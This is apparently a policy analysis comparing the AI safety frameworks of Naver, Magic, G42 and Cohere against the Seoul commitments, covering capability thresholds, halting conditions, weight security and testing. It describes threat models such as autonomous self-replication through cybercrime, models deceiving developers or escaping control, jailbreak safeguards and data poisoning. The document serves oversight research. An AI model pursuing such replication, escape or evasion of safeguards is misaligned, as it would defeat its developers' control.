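| What Naver assesses | AI systems, with a focus on frontier models | AI services, including combinations of models |
| Main risks | Loss of control and misuse | Harm to life and safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
| Meaning of "special" | Sensitive work such as biochemistry | Areas of high-impact AI under South Korean law |
| Timing of reviews | Every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, at no fixed interval |
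| Response to the highest risk | Do not release | Assess the impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |

Under version 2.0, the imaginary chemistry chatbot would be a general service with a broad scope, and Naver would have to set up suitable safety measures before launch, much as in 2024. The requirements for the drug-research model change much more. In 2024, a high need for guardrails would have kept it from release. Now, even if the law counts its field as high-impact and Naver expects the impact to be high, the matrix requires only an assessment before launch and more evaluation afterwards.

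None of the new cells forbids a launch. Naver says it uses its safety evaluations to determine whether a service "meets our safety standards", which implies that a service can fail. But it does not publish the standards or commit to any particular response if a service fails.

### The disappearance of loss of control

Version 2.0 does not mention loss of control, the three-month cycle, the sixfold rule, training compute or biochemical weapons. Naver uses the word "frontier" only once, to describe what the 2024 framework was for. The policy still covers misuse, since Naver explains that it refined the earlier misuse risks into the new categories.

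The policy comes closest to addressing loss of control in a passage near the end about agents, which reason and act on their own within limits that users set. Naver promises to examine any new risks that such services bring but doesn't name any. On a generous reading, the physical safety of members of society could also cover a biological attack or a system that escapes control, but Naver has no procedure for finding either danger. In its safety evaluation, Naver checks whether a service works as intended and whether it produces harmful or inaccurate output. A dangerous ability might not show up in ordinary use, which is why the leading companies test versions of their models with the safeguards removed.

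The new policy seems meant to replace the old reviews. A company that calls one version "Beta" and the next "2.0" normally intends the second to replace the first, and Lee describes version 2.0 as an update. But the reviews may continue alongside it. Naver has not announced their end, and its website still carries the 2024 document. That copy names the AI Safety Center, which Naver founded in March 2026, as its manager, so someone has updated it since 2024.

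If Naver has dropped the reviews, it owes the public an explanation under the Seoul text that AGORA archived. Naver has given three reasons for adding services, but none of them justifies no longer looking for loss of control, and the spread of agents is, if anything, a reason to look more closely.

### Does version 2.0 still answer the Seoul commitments?

In some respects, Version 2.0 meets the Seoul commitments better than the 2024 framework did. Naver now examines in detail the context in which people use a model, which is part of Commitment I. Version 2.0 also assigns responsibilities more clearly, as Commitment VI requires, with a dedicated safety centre and the board as the final authority. Naver names South Korea's AI Safety Institute and Telecommunications Technology Association among its partners. It also promises to seek advice from independent experts on evaluations and important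 decisions, but does not name them or promise to publish their findings.

Version 2.0 falls short on the commitments that deal with severe risks. It does not set the thresholds in Commitment II, because it names no level of risk that Naver would refuse to tolerate. Without one, it also cannot meet Commitment IV, the halting condition. The 2024 matrix at least had a cell in which Naver would not release a system. Naver's focus on services is compatible with Commitment II, which lets companies base their thresholds on the setting in which people use a model. Version 2.0 still has nothing about securing unreleased weights, which Commitment III gives as an example of a security measure.

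Of the elements METR lists, Naver has therefore dropped its condition for halting deployment, and arguably its timetable for evaluations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also weakened some of their promises between 2024 and 2026, but all three kept capability thresholds for weapons. Naver had no such thresholds, and it has now removed most of what it had instead.

Version 2.0 never mentions the Seoul commitments, and in it Naver does not claim to fall outside them because it no longer has a frontier model. That defense would be plausible in 2026, but to make it Naver would have to withdraw what it wrote about HyperCLOVA X in 2024.

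### How Naver has applied version 2.0

Naver has put real work into its current policy. Lee reports that Naver applied its new consultation process, which covers a service from planning to the period after launch, to AI Tab, a service it had unveiled in June. *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (정, 2026) reports that Naver published a progress report in September 2026 with examples from its services. 이데일리's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) gives headline figures of 110 separate risks and 10,000 checks. This is far more detail than the framework contains, and it suggests that Naver takes product safety seriously.

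유 (2026) wrote in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은* that Naver and its rival Kakao were widening their safety management in the same direction as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is a fair description of the move towards services and agents, but the companies differ in that OpenAI and Google DeepMind still test the underlying models against thresholds for severe harm.

The lack of such a threshold may first matter for Naver in cybersecurity. *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현* (장, 2026) reports that the company has decided to commit 4,000 of its own graphics processors, worth about 200 billion won, to a project for security-specialised AI. The argument for the project is that South Korea needs its own model so that it doesn't have to rely on foreign ones in a national crisis. A model that is good at defending computer systems is likely to contain a lot of knowledge about attacking them. Under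 the 2024 matrix, Naver would probably have had to treat it as a special-purpose system and either restrict it to authorised users or not release it. Version 2.0 contains neither rule, and its strictest treatment would apply only if the model's use counted as high-impact under the AI Basic Act.

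## Magic: a coding benchmark that sets off the full policy

Magic is a small American start-up that trains models to write software. The investor CapitalG's page *Magic* names Eric Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro as its founders and describes it as a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Sequoia Capital, another investor, says Magic aims to automate AI research as well as code generation. Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (August 2024) presented models trained to reason over up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) at once, on the theory that a programming model works better when it can see all of a developer's code.

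Magic published its safety framework, the AGI Readiness Policy, no later than November 2024. The 2024 edition of METR's survey, last revised that month, links to it. The British government didn't add Magic to its list of signatories until 7 February 2025, so Magic appears to have written its framework before signing the commitments. The order isn't certain, because the government gave the date it updated the list, not the dates the new companies agreed.

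Unlike Naver, Magic described the dangers in some detail, but put off writing the tests until its models were good enough at programming to need them.

### Four threat models

A threat model is a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. Magic named four, each with a level of ability that would require strong mitigations. METR quotes them in full.

| Threat model | Magic's level for strong mitigations | Anthropic's threshold in February 2025 |
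|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | Finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure becomes at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker; or the model gets at a major government's classified information; or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure | None |
| AI research and development | The model dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, or can replace senior machine learning researchers | Two years of average progress within one year |
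| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Given its own weights and told to do so, the model can keep itself running through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies | None |
| Biological weapons assistance | A non-expert can make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert can make a new biological threat | Significant help to people with basic technical training |

The cyberoffense level is the most concrete of the four. A tester could try to estimate whether a model makes an attack ten times cheaper, but would need a good idea of what the attack costs without AI. The undergraduate example specifies the attacker's skill, time and budget, which makes it easier to argue about than a word like "significantly".

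Magic covered more threats than Anthropic did, but this is a little less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI's category of model autonomy already included both AI research and self-replication. Magic's biological threshold is also higher and narrower than Anthropic's, which covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. A model that guided a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent would cross Anthropic's threshold but none of Magic's. Magic was also less sure that biology belonged on the list, and introduced it with the word "potentially".

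The replication level covers what a model can do when told to. Magic had no threshold for a model that deceives its developers or tries to escape unprompted. Google set two thresholds for this danger in February 2025.

The level for AI research differs from the others because Magic's purpose is to build a system that can do this work. If the business succeeds, the model will reach a level at which the company's own policy requires strong mitigations. A company can hope that its product never becomes dangerous for cyberattacks or weapons, or train it to refuse those requests, but Magic can't do either with the ability it intends to sell.

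Magic called all four levels "high-level" and "illustrative". It promised to develop detailed dangerous capability evaluations for them, with advice from relevant experts, before deploying frontier coding models. Until then, outsiders could learn from the levels what Magic was worried about, but not which test results would show that a model had reached one.

### What happens when a model passes 50%

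The rest of Magic's policy takes effect if a model correctly answers more than 50% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, at the end of a training run. Magic also set thresholds on private coding benchmarks, which outsiders cannot run.

If a model finished training with a score of 55%, Magic's engineers, who run the benchmarks and may bring in outside advisers, would immediately tell the company's leadership and board. Magic would then have to write a full system of dangerous capability evaluations and planned mitigations into the policy before any "substantial further model development" and before releasing the model to the public. If adequate tests weren't ready when the score came in, development would stop until they were. Magic would then run the tests and, if the risk under any of the four threat models passed a "red-line", apply its protections. In the worst case,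 it would delay or pause development until it had mitigated or contained the dangerous ability.

So the policy has two different pauses, and the first is unusual. In the halting clauses that METR quotes from other companies, developers stop because a model is dangerous or because their safeguards or risk-handling mechanisms call for it. Magic would stop because it had no adequate way to find out whether its model was dangerous. This was the right promise for a company that had postponed its tests, since it removes most of the benefit of postponing them for too long.

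Magic did not define "substantial", however, so it could continue with modest improvements while it wrote the tests, at least if it considered its existing ones adequate. The condition on release applies only to public deployment, but a company that wants to automate AI research could do a great deal with an unreleased model. For internal use, Magic wrote only that automated detection of misuse "may also apply".

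Magic separately promises that before releasing a model that exceeds the current frontier of coding performance, it will test the model for dangerous capabilities and make sure it has sufficient protective measures. This threshold rises as the industry's best models improve, so a Magic model that stayed slightly behind the best one available would never meet it, however dangerous both models were. The fixed score of 50% is therefore the more important of the two conditions.

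Magic can raise that score if its board approves, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. It must justify the change with public evidence that models above the old threshold can spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. The rule is good on paper because it prevents Magic from weakening the trigger merely for convenience. It also provided for a real problem, since 50% soon stopped being a remarkable score. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% on version 6 of LiveCodeBench for its model MAI-Thinking-1.

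### The protections, and what METR found missing

Magic wrote more about the theft of model weights than about misuse by customers, because refusals and monitoring generally don't stop someone who has stolen the model. Naver's 2024 framework overlooked this point. Following a report by RAND, Magic promised strong internal access controls and enough security to make theft "extremely difficult" for criminals and other non-state attackers, and eventually for states. The goal of protecting against states went further than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and would be demanding for a start-up, but Magic gave no date for reaching it.

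The weakness is that Magic will introduce these measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at one of the four threats. By then the weights of a proficient model already exist, and someone could steal them before the new security is ready. Unlike Google, Magic did not build in a safety margin here. It also reversed Anthropic's burden of proof by waiting for evidence of danger.

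Magic gave two examples of mitigations for misuse. It would train models to refuse harmful requests, such as writing exploits, and it might use classifiers to screen their outputs. It expected to need others, and promised to publish the full set by the time it finished implementing the policy. Both examples suit cyberattacks, but they help much less with AI research, where dangerous requests look like ordinary ones and the most important user may be Magic itself.

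METR found seven of its nine common elements in Magic's policy, two more than in Naver's. The seven were capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment mitigations, a condition for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, accountability arrangements and a procedure for updates. METR reached the same result in March and December 2025. The policy lacked a condition for halting deployment and a plan to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Naver's 2024 framework had a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development.

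METR's first negative finding seems a bit strict. Magic wrote that it would require mitigations before making a model widely available if the evaluations "trigger", and it barred public release of any model above 50% until the full policy was in place. Taken at face value, this is a promise to hold back a dangerous model. But Magic does not plainly state that it will not release a model if the mitigations fail.

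The other omission is more serious, because weak testing could mislead Magic both in the coding score that activates the policy and in the dangerous capability evaluations that follow. Magic's trigger doesn't specify the number of attempts, the tools or the version of the test. A model might score 45% with one attempt at each problem and 60% with several, or after a little more training on programming. In 2026 one of Magic's models solved just over 90% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and all of them with sixteen.

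METR also remarked that Magic and xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks much more than the other companies did. This helps outsiders, since anyone with access to a released model can check its LiveCodeBench score. But a programming test measures nothing about biology, so one of Magic's four threat models depends on a trigger that has little to do with it.

### Magic's models in 2026

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic's research update of 8 September 2026, reports that the company trained a small model with its long-context design in late 2024. Its attempts to train larger versions then repeatedly failed, and it spent much of the following period making training stable. The update dates three new generations of the model to early 2026, July and September. The delay may explain why the policy went unused at first, because for more than a year Magic perhaps had no model good enough to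 activate it.

Magic now trains models with a trillion parameters and thinks it is probably the smallest team in the world doing so. It matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, before the later training that turns a base model into a usable assistant. Magic used about a fiftieth of the computing power and spent roughly $500,000. A model from a training run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat every open base model in the comparison at predicting unseen code, research papers and solutions to mathematical problems.

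Magic then gave its best model a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. The model solved 72% of a private set of 400 competition problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all of them and Claude 5.1 solved 98%, but xAI's Grok 4.6 solved only 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%. Magic is still behind the leaders, although it presumably used far less reinforcement learning than any of them. It is no longer obvious that the company has nothing to test.

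These results also bear on what a trigger should measure. Naver suggested using training compute as an indicator of performance. Magic's September model used less than half the compute of its early 2026 model, but Magic says its method is now roughly 260 times as efficient as it was then. A trigger based on raw compute would have shown a decline, while a benchmark score, whatever its faults, would have risen.

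The update contains no LiveCodeBench score, and Magic does not appear to have published one elsewhere. Judging from other measurements, the September model would very likely score at least 50% after some training on programming. It predicts unseen code better than DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model does, and Microsoft's model, which also has a trillion parameters, scored far above 50% in June. Magic considers tests unreliable when they require a base model to produce answers, so it may have finished several training runs without a score it would consider meaningful. The policy doesn't make clear whether such a run counts.

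If a model did pass 50%, Magic should have stopped until it had adequate tests, and it should have added the full system of tests and mitigations to its policy before substantial further development. There is no public sign that it expanded its policy in this way. METR's index of frameworks gives a date of last update for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for Magic. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Magic may have raised its threshold, as the policy allows, but it has announced no such change. By 2026 it could have justified a higher threshold by pointing to the many models above 50% that had spread without catastrophe. That argument would not support a much higher threshold, however, given OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capabilities.

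Magic may also have written its evaluations and kept them private. Outsiders can't tell whether it has tested any of its models for help with cyberattacks, replication or weapons, or whether its board has received the quarterly reports Magic promised it. Magic did evaluate its models' knowledge of AI research, one of the 167 subjects it tested, but presented the result as a measure of progress rather than a check on danger.

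The only news of the policy is in a footnote to the September update: Magic plans to publish a new version covering "deployment gates", safety requirements during reinforcement learning and its approach to alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend). Magic had not yet released the model, so it could still publish the new policy before the public gets access. Meanwhile, it intended to scale up reinforcement learning and keep improving its pretraining. A revision before release would meet the part of the 2024 promise about deployment, but it would come too late for the part about development if one of the models trained in 2026 had already passed 50%.

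## G42: a framework built like those of the leading companies

G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. In its announcement, G42 (2025) credited METR and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, with supporting the work. The framework has the same main parts as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR found all nine of its common elements in the framework, though it had helped to shape the document it was judging.

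### What G42 monitors

G42 monitors its models for two dangerous capabilities, help with biological weapons and offensive cybersecurity. Its summary page lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible future additions. The announcement, however, includes "autonomous decision-making risks" among the subjects of the thresholds. Cabral, in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, reports that G42's internal risk analysis, with advice from outside experts, would cover autonomous operations in specialised fields. G42 therefore meant to study autonomy, but a model that could copy itself or evade its developers would not have crossed either threshold.

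G42 gave at least some reasons for the risks it left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on whether they justified excluding particular risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%, a low threshold that Google DeepMind and Meta did not reach.

G42's cybersecurity threshold is vague. A model crosses it by automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. Since every target is either unsecured or secured, the phrase excludes nothing. The definition also gives no figure, unlike Magic's cyberoffense level and one of Google's in February 2025, which both specified a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack.

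### Where the biological threshold lies

G42 describes its biological threshold twice. The first description, in a short list near the beginning, is the point at which a model "could facilitate biological security threats". An outsider can't use this to judge when a model has crossed the threshold, because a search engine or a good textbook could also facilitate such a threat. METR noted in March 2025 that language models could already give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon. Read literally, the threshold would have required G42 to treat many chatbots then on the market as dangerous.

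The fuller definition that follows is much better. A model crosses the threshold if it enables someone with only introductory experience of biology to develop a biological weapon, for instance by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes. It also crosses the threshold if it helps design new biological weapons that could do substantially more damage.

The first half of this definition resembles OpenAI's high rating, which also refers to introductory biology. It is also close to the wording that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found in most published frameworks: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

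G42 specifies only the attacker's education, whereas Anthropic's CBRN-3 also sets a time limit and uses the online resources of 2023 as a baseline for comparison.

Suppose testers give ten first-year biology students access to a model, and six produce a workable plan for growing a pathogen. Anthropic's testers would need to know how many of the students could have done the same with the internet of 2023, which is a clear question but hard to answer. G42's testers would have to decide whether the model "enabled" the six or merely saved them time, and the definition doesn't specify a baseline. If none of the students could have produced a plan without the model, both companies should conclude that it crosses the threshold. If four could have, Anthropic's testers would argue about whether the difference was significant, while G42's might not agree on what they were measuring.

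G42's threshold, like Magic's, is limited to biology, while CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. For new biological weapons, however, G42's wording is stricter, because Anthropic covered novel weapons design mainly under a higher threshold, CBRN-4. That threshold is for models that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. A model could help design a new biological weapon, and so cross G42's threshold, long before it reached CBRN-4.

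With G42's definition, an outsider can therefore judge a clear case but not a borderline one. It still comes closer than Naver or Magic did to meeting the Seoul requirement that it be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

G42 also raised the problem of biological design tools, which few companies mention. Scientists use these AI systems, which work with biological data such as protein sequences, to design molecules. Tests with first-year students reveal little about the danger of a tool made for experts. G42 acknowledged that there was less research on evaluating these tools and called it critical to develop measures for them over time. The problem matters more for G42 than for a company that only makes chatbots, because G42 says its work extends to molecular biology.

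### Four levels of protection

G42 grades its protections on two scales. The Deployment Mitigation Levels cover misuse of products it offers outside the company. The Security Mitigation Levels cover theft of model weights and other sensitive data. The table combines the aims METR quotes with example measures from G42's summary.

| Level | Deployment: preventing misuse | Security: preventing theft |
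|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards, with nothing new for catastrophic risks | Nothing new for catastrophic risks; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably use jailbreaks to get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Measures: real-time monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Malicious people and organisations, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to get the weights. Measures: access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
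| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse. Measures: red-teaming, phased rollouts, adversarial testing | Security withstands concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. Measures: encryption, access controls involving several parties, and a "zero-trust" design that verifies every request |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted attempts with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts, with state support, to steal weights |

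G42's security levels specify which attackers each one should stop, which makes them clearer than Magic's promise to make theft "extremely difficult". Stelling and colleagues, who work or have worked at SaferAI, praised the levels as very well defined for this reason, and disclosed that SaferAI had contributed to the framework. The praise is only partly deserved, because levels 3 and 4 are nearly identical. Level 4 is if anything narrower, since it leaves out algorithmic secrets. A security engineer could not tell from these descriptions what to add when a model moves from level 3 to level 4.

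Taken literally, G42's security level 2 is very demanding. G42 wants theft to be highly unlikely even by a state-sponsored organisation, which goes further than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard or the security that Google recommended for its weapons threshold. The measures G42 lists for level 2 look weak for that goal, and it lists encryption only for level 3.

Deployment level 2 is also odd, because it covers more kinds of harm than the thresholds that trigger it. G42 wants to block advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as disinformation and fraud, but a model only needs these protections once it has crossed the threshold for biology or cyberattacks. A model that was good only at chemistry would stay at level 1, so it would not need the protections against advice on nerve agents.

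### One model from the first test to release

G42 promises to evaluate its models throughout their life, which is less specific than Naver's quarterly reviews.

G42 first runs preliminary tests, using public benchmarks and some of its own. If the model scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that is "definitively below" the threshold, G42 presumes that its model is below it too. This saves a company behind the frontier from much expensive testing. The rule is still fairly strict, because the other model must be clearly below the threshold. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its best models were, so a G42 model would not have passed merely by being a little weaker than one of those. The benchmarks are the weak point, since a model could do badly on a general biology quiz and still be good at the particular laboratory steps an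 attacker needs.

The Arabic model scores too high for the presumption to apply, so G42 moves to in-depth evaluations. Its testers use careful prompting, fine-tuning and software tools to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. They may also test it in Arabic. G42 thus applies Naver's point about local languages to dangerous capabilities, where it is at least as useful as in tests for social bias.

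The testers conclude that the model could enable a first-year student to develop a biological weapon, so it has crossed the threshold. G42 now appears to need level 2 on both scales. METR's excerpts don't state this directly, but G42 gives level 3 in them as an example of what a later, more advanced threshold would require.

The product team adds monitoring and filters, and red-teamers then try to bypass them. If a determined user can still reliably extract weapons advice, the model has not reached deployment level 2 and G42 must restrict its deployment. "Restrict" is weaker than the promise in Seoul not to deploy such a model. G42 could plausibly withdraw the public chatbot and continue to offer the model to a few approved hospitals. That might be safe, but under this wording, G42 decides how much restriction is enough.

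Security has a separate halting condition. If G42 cannot reach security level 2, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. G42 could therefore keep improving a model internally if its weights were well protected, even if its defences against jailbreaks were poor. Anthropic made the same distinction. One reason for it is that customers cannot jailbreak a model before they have access to it, but this leaves out the dangers of using a model internally. Both of G42's conditions use the word "must", so they are firmer than Google's statement that its response "may involve" a hold.

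The threshold also limits open release, though G42 did not spell this out in its summary. Once the Arabic model crosses the biological threshold, G42 can't release it as an open-weight model without breaking its own rules. G42 mentions open release only at security level 1, and at level 2 it has to keep the weights away from malicious people, which it can't do after publishing them. Few of the smaller signatories have accepted such a limit, even by implication.

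Finally, G42 promises to update the framework when a model reaches a threshold, by defining a more advanced threshold with stronger protections. Until then, no threshold triggers the protections at levels 3 and 4. The rule makes sense for a company that does not expect to need those levels soon, but G42 would be working out what counts as a more dangerous model when it already had a dangerous one. The rule also does not require G42 to stop training in the meantime, as Magic promised to do if it lacked adequate tests.

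### The three-phase rollout

G42 acknowledged that not all of this was ready in February 2025 and divided the work into three phases. In the first six months, it would set up governance and basic security and define the dangerous capabilities. In the next six, it would expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. After a year, it would move on to continuous improvement, new safety technology and collaboration with outsiders.

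This is more candid than publishing a framework and implying that it already works, but it left a gap in the safeguards. If the Arabic model had finished training in April 2025, it would have needed real-time monitoring and red-teaming that G42 did not plan to expand until August. G42 would have had to restrict the model, and perhaps pause its development, until the safeguards were ready. The plan is safe only if G42 would have done this with a product it wanted to sell.

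The first phase also implies that the definitions published in February were provisional. More precise ones should have been ready by August 2025 and could have supplied the missing baseline for the biological threshold. In a later edition of its survey, METR listed newer versions of the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no version number for G42's. G42 may have improved its definitions without publishing them, which would help its testers but not outsiders.

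The lack of a listed revision is also weak evidence that G42 had not found any model that reached a threshold, because G42 has to revise the framework when one does. But G42 may also have been slow to update the framework, or may never have run the in-depth tests because the presumption always applied.

### What G42 has delivered

G42 released the X-Risks Leaderboard on the day it published the framework. G42 describes it as an open platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard uses a set of safety tests from Inception, a G42 company. Inception's chief executive, Andrew Jackson, is also G42's chief responsible AI officer and leads G42's Frontier AI Governance Board.

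The leaderboard fits G42's testing procedure well. G42 can presume that a model is safe only after comparing its scores with those of another developer's model, and anyone could check that comparison on a public ranking that included both. The leaderboard also covers chemistry, which the thresholds do not. But a ranking shows only which models score higher, so someone still has to decide which score is dangerous. Nor can it replace the in-depth evaluations, in which testers adapt a model and give it tools. Press coverage of the leaderboard seems to date from its launch, so it is unclear how long G42 kept adding new models.

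G42 also promised an annual external review and a transparency report with safety findings and risk assessments. According to Cabral, G42 would produce both internal and public reports. If the year began when G42 published the framework, the first review and public report were due by February 2026.

G42 described the external review in its framework as a check that the framework is adequate and compares well with industry standards, but in its announcement as a way to ensure compliance. A reviewer could find the framework's text excellent without checking whether G42 had tested its latest model. A review of compliance would be far more useful for judging G42's record.

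The outside assessments do not show whether G42 has kept its promises. METR compared the companies' texts. Stelling and colleagues chose to score only the frameworks, and warned that a company may do more than it writes or fail to follow through. Their scores for G42 therefore show only that its framework is well constructed.

Open-weight releases, such as K2 Think, which G42 released with partners, are a better test of G42's practice. Because G42 mentions open release only at security level 1, publishing a model's weights implies a judgement that its hazardous capabilities are minimal. G42 can reach that judgement through the benchmark comparison or in-depth evaluations, and could easily describe either in the model's documentation. A description of the comparison would need little more than the other model's name, the reason for thinking that model safe and both sets of scores.

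In its summary, G42 promises an annual transparency report but does not mention one for each model. For a model that runs on G42's own servers, a delay of several months between release and report may be acceptable, since G42 can withdraw the model if the report reveals a problem. For an open-weight model, thousands of people could download the weights long before the report appears.

G42 wrote its testing rules for "our models", but it also releases models jointly with other organisations. When several organisations build a model together, each can assume that another has done the dangerous capability evaluations. G42 could remove this doubt by stating who tested each model that carries its name, and against which threshold.

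## Cohere: a framework that declines to set catastrophic-risk thresholds

Unlike G42, Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, declined to set capability thresholds for catastrophic risks. It considered the thresholds that other developers had set and decided that the science was too immature to support them. Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit, and named the Seoul commitments as one of the industry pledges behind it. It wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments already have with AI.

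### The five components

Cohere divides its framework into risk identification, risk assessment and mitigation, risk assurance, transparency, and outside research and engagement.

Cohere identifies risks by examining what its models can do, weaknesses in its own computer systems, and the harm the models could cause where customers use them. It separates malicious use, such as generating material for a cybercrime, from harmful output in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. The risks to its systems include theft of a model and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data.

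Cohere's mitigations cover security and model behaviour. The company applies its tightest internal access controls to unreleased model weights, rebalances training data that under-represents some groups, and filters unsafe outputs. It also offers customers "Safety Modes". A news organisation that needs to write about historical violence can choose the "contextual" mode, while a company giving the model to all its staff can choose the "strict" one. Cohere also tries to limit unnecessary refusals, which it treats as a possible harm. For example, a model that often refused to summarise CVs written in other languages would disadvantage those applicants.

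For assurance, Cohere runs its own evaluations and red-teaming, and before significant releases it hires outsiders to try to break into the software packages that contain its models. Customers can also run their own tests. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision on release. The last two components consist mostly of publishing documentation, giving independent researchers subsidised access to its models, paying outsiders who find security flaws, and helping to write industry standards.

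Many customers run Cohere's models on their own servers, where Cohere cannot see how customers use them. This protects customers' data, but Cohere can watch for misuse and close abusive accounts only on systems it can see. Elsewhere it relies on customers to monitor for misuse, so the checks before release matter more.

### Harms in a business setting

Cohere rates possible harms by how likely and how severe they would be in the workplaces where customers use its models. It gives four examples and calls the ratings illustrative.

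| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | The model summarises CVs for managers who are hiring | High | High |
| Insecure code | The model writes code for developers who manage company data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user prompts a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | A user prompts the model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

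The first two harms are accidental and the other two are deliberate. Cohere rates deliberate misuse as unlikely because employers usually control what staff do with company tools. An employee who asks the office assistant for malware risks being caught and dismissed, unlike an anonymous user of a public chatbot. Cohere acknowledges that the risks would differ if the same model were used in a consumer product.

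Although Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere the lowest overall score of the twelve companies they assessed, they considered its way of prioritising risks the best of the group. Cohere's ratings of likelihood and severity explain why it works harder on biased hiring summaries than most developers do. But Cohere has no rule for turning a rating into a decision. A harm rated high on both does not block a release, and the table does not specify how far Cohere must reduce a risk before it is acceptable.

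The table also seems inconsistent with Cohere's *Usage Policy*, which bans automated decisions about people in areas such as employment but exempts back-office uses, such as summarising documents, from its list of high-risk activities. Summarising CVs for a human manager would seem to fall under this exemption, yet it is the only example in the framework that Cohere rated high for both likelihood and severity.

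### No significant regression

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched. It calls this its "bright line" for whether a model is acceptable. If a new model does worse, Cohere investigates and fixes the problem before release.

One of Cohere's tests is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias. According to Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, it contains nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A new model that produced noticeably more biased text than the last one would fail, however good it was at everything else. Cohere also turned a red-teaming exercise into a permanent test of whether models still follow safety instructions after the instructions are reworded, and ran it on later versions.

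One advantage of this test is that it applies at every launch, whereas Magic's policy could go unused for more than a year because no model had activated it. The test also stops Cohere from trading safety for performance on any harm the company measures, because each new version has to match any improvement the previous one made.

However, a model can pass and still be much more dangerous than its predecessor. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the new model solved 25% of Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks done through a computer's command line, while its predecessor, Command A Reasoning, solved 3%. If both models refused 95% of requests for malware (an invented figure) and succeeded at malware about as often as they did on the benchmark, the new model would produce working malware about eight times as often.

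| Out of 1,000 requests for malware | Older model | Newer model, same refusals | Newer model, better refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refused | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Requests that get through | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Success rate on those requests | 3% | 25% | 25% |
| Working programs | 1.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

If Cohere measured only refusals, it would find no regression in the second case and an improvement in the third, even though the number of working programs would rise about eightfold in the second and fivefold in the third. The exact numbers mean little, because writing malware may be easier or harder than the benchmark's tasks. But a refusal rate measures how often a safeguard fails, and each failure does more damage as a model becomes more capable.

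The test would detect a fall in refusals from 95% to 85%, but not a new ability in an area that Cohere does not measure. For example, if the newer model could guide a biology student through growing a pathogen and the older one could not, comparing them on bias, insecure code and refusals would not reveal the difference. Red-teamers would probably not look for this ability either, because Cohere bases its red-teaming on realistic uses by its customers.

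Using earlier models as the standard also has smaller problems. The first model in a series has no predecessor, so its faults can become the accepted level for later models. Cohere does not define "significant", and a series of small declines could add up to a large one, although comparing each model with several older ones would help. Cohere also does not publish a full list of its tests, so the standard is less clear to outsiders than to its own staff.

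### The argument against thresholds

A capability threshold is useful only if a model that crosses it makes severe harm more likely. Cohere argues that nobody has shown this convincingly. Studies of catastrophic abilities often don't explain clearly how the harm would come about, or lack a developed method for testing that explanation. Biology studies focus on whether a model helps people find information, but an attacker would still have to obtain materials and equipment, carry out delicate laboratory work, and release the result successfully.

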